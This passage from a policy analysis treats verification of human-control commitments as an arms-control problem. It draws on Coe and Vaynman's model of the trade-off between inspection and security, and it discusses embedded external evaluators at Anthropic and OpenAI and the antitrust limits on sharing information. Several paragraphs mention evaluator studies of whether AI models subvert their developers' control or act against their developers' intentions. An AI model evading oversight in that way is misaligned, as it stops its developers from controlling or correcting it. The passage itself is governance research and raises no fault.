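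Inspectors would also need an agreed definition of human control. States have not yet defined which actions the term covers in nuclear decisions, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025).

### When inspection reveals too much

An inspection thorough enough to expose cheating may also expose secrets that make the inspected side easier to defeat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can arm in secret and its rival can monitor it. The rival offers favourable terms in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it discovers an attempt to arm. The first state will not cheat covertly if

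δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two sides, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the state is when newly armed than when punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward a state that cheats expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

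Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 2 and k = 0.05. The rival then needs at least an 8% chance of detecting an attempt in each round if G is 4, and at least a 30% chance if G is 8. Reducing the temptation and improving detection are therefore substitutes, as in the repeated games described earlier. But the rival's signal here is public and never gives a false alarm, so the model leaves out the difficulty that private noise creates.

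Inspections raise τ, but they may also reveal where the inspected state is weak. If the rival learns enough, it will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping to the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and no agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

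Their historical cases fit this pattern. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s even after suspending its weapons programmes, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The INF Treaty, which included inspections, was an exception, and it became possible once the two governments judged the risk to be mild.

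Human control of weapons is close to the worst case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. They expect verification to conflict severely with security when the thing to be limited is small, quick to change and located near other secrets. An approval step in command software has all three properties. To check that it works, inspectors might have to learn how a state detects attacks and how orders reach its forces, which an enemy would also need to know to disable them.

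An inspection need not reveal everything it examines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Baker and colleagues propose automated tests that examine confidential models and code but output only a yes or a no. If both sides received that answer at the same moment, they would have a public signal without making the confidential material public. But they would first have to trust the equipment, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. A "no" also gives little help in deciding whether a violation was deliberate, and the follow-up that Baker and colleagues suggest for unclear results can include revealing more.

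States can also choose promises that outsiders can check, as they did with warships. Checking a ban on autonomous weapons in a particular area, for example, requires less access than checking a rule about how their software requests approval, though the ban also achieves less. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that restrictions on AI are hard to verify and includes self-imposed limits among its principles, but such limits do not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

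### Outside evaluators at AI firms

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called such access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow the development of the most advanced models.

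In November, OpenAI followed with embedded assessments by four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as evaluating the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

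The published reports are a shared signal because rivals can all read them, but rivals cannot see the evidence behind them. The conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe has already arisen with these reports. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A rival cannot tell from a deletion whether it protects a trade secret or conceals a broken promise. METR has the right to state whether its findings depended significantly on deleted material, which reduces this problem if the rival trusts METR.

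Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticizes METR for having close social ties to AI companies, too few staff and only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. The last point matters less for rivals than for the public, because if a firm expelled its evaluators, its rivals could treat that as a warning and respond immediately, whereas they might not notice a secret violation for years.

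None of the announced assessments covers whether a person took a specified class of decisions. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether anyone would notice. METR's report on Anthropic concerns how much AI speeds up research there, which is relevant to how much work people have handed over but not to who makes the final decisions. The method could also be used to check human control, however. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. A firm could claim that a person approves every change to how a model is trained, and evaluators with access to its records and staff could look for exceptions.

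They would need to be free to use what the staff told them. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms restrict the kind of evidence that would best show whether a human had really made a decision.

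METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest example so far of a third party gathering signals from several rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these firms would act against their developers' intentions. In a similar exercise, a third party could ask each firm the same questions about human approval and publish all the answers on the same day.

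### Competition law

Competition law limits how firms can make promises enforceable, because many of the methods also help cartels. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and exchanges of sensitive information between rivals can break these rules or serve as evidence of a violation. If AI developers compared training plans and release dates to check each other's safety promises, they could use the same information to slow down together and keep prices high.

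An evaluator that reports only whether each firm kept its promise avoids most of this exchange. The promise itself could still raise antitrust problems if it delayed products, and a safety motive is not always a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A government could avoid this problem by legally requiring human approval, since each firm would then have to comply whether or not it had an agreement with its rivals.
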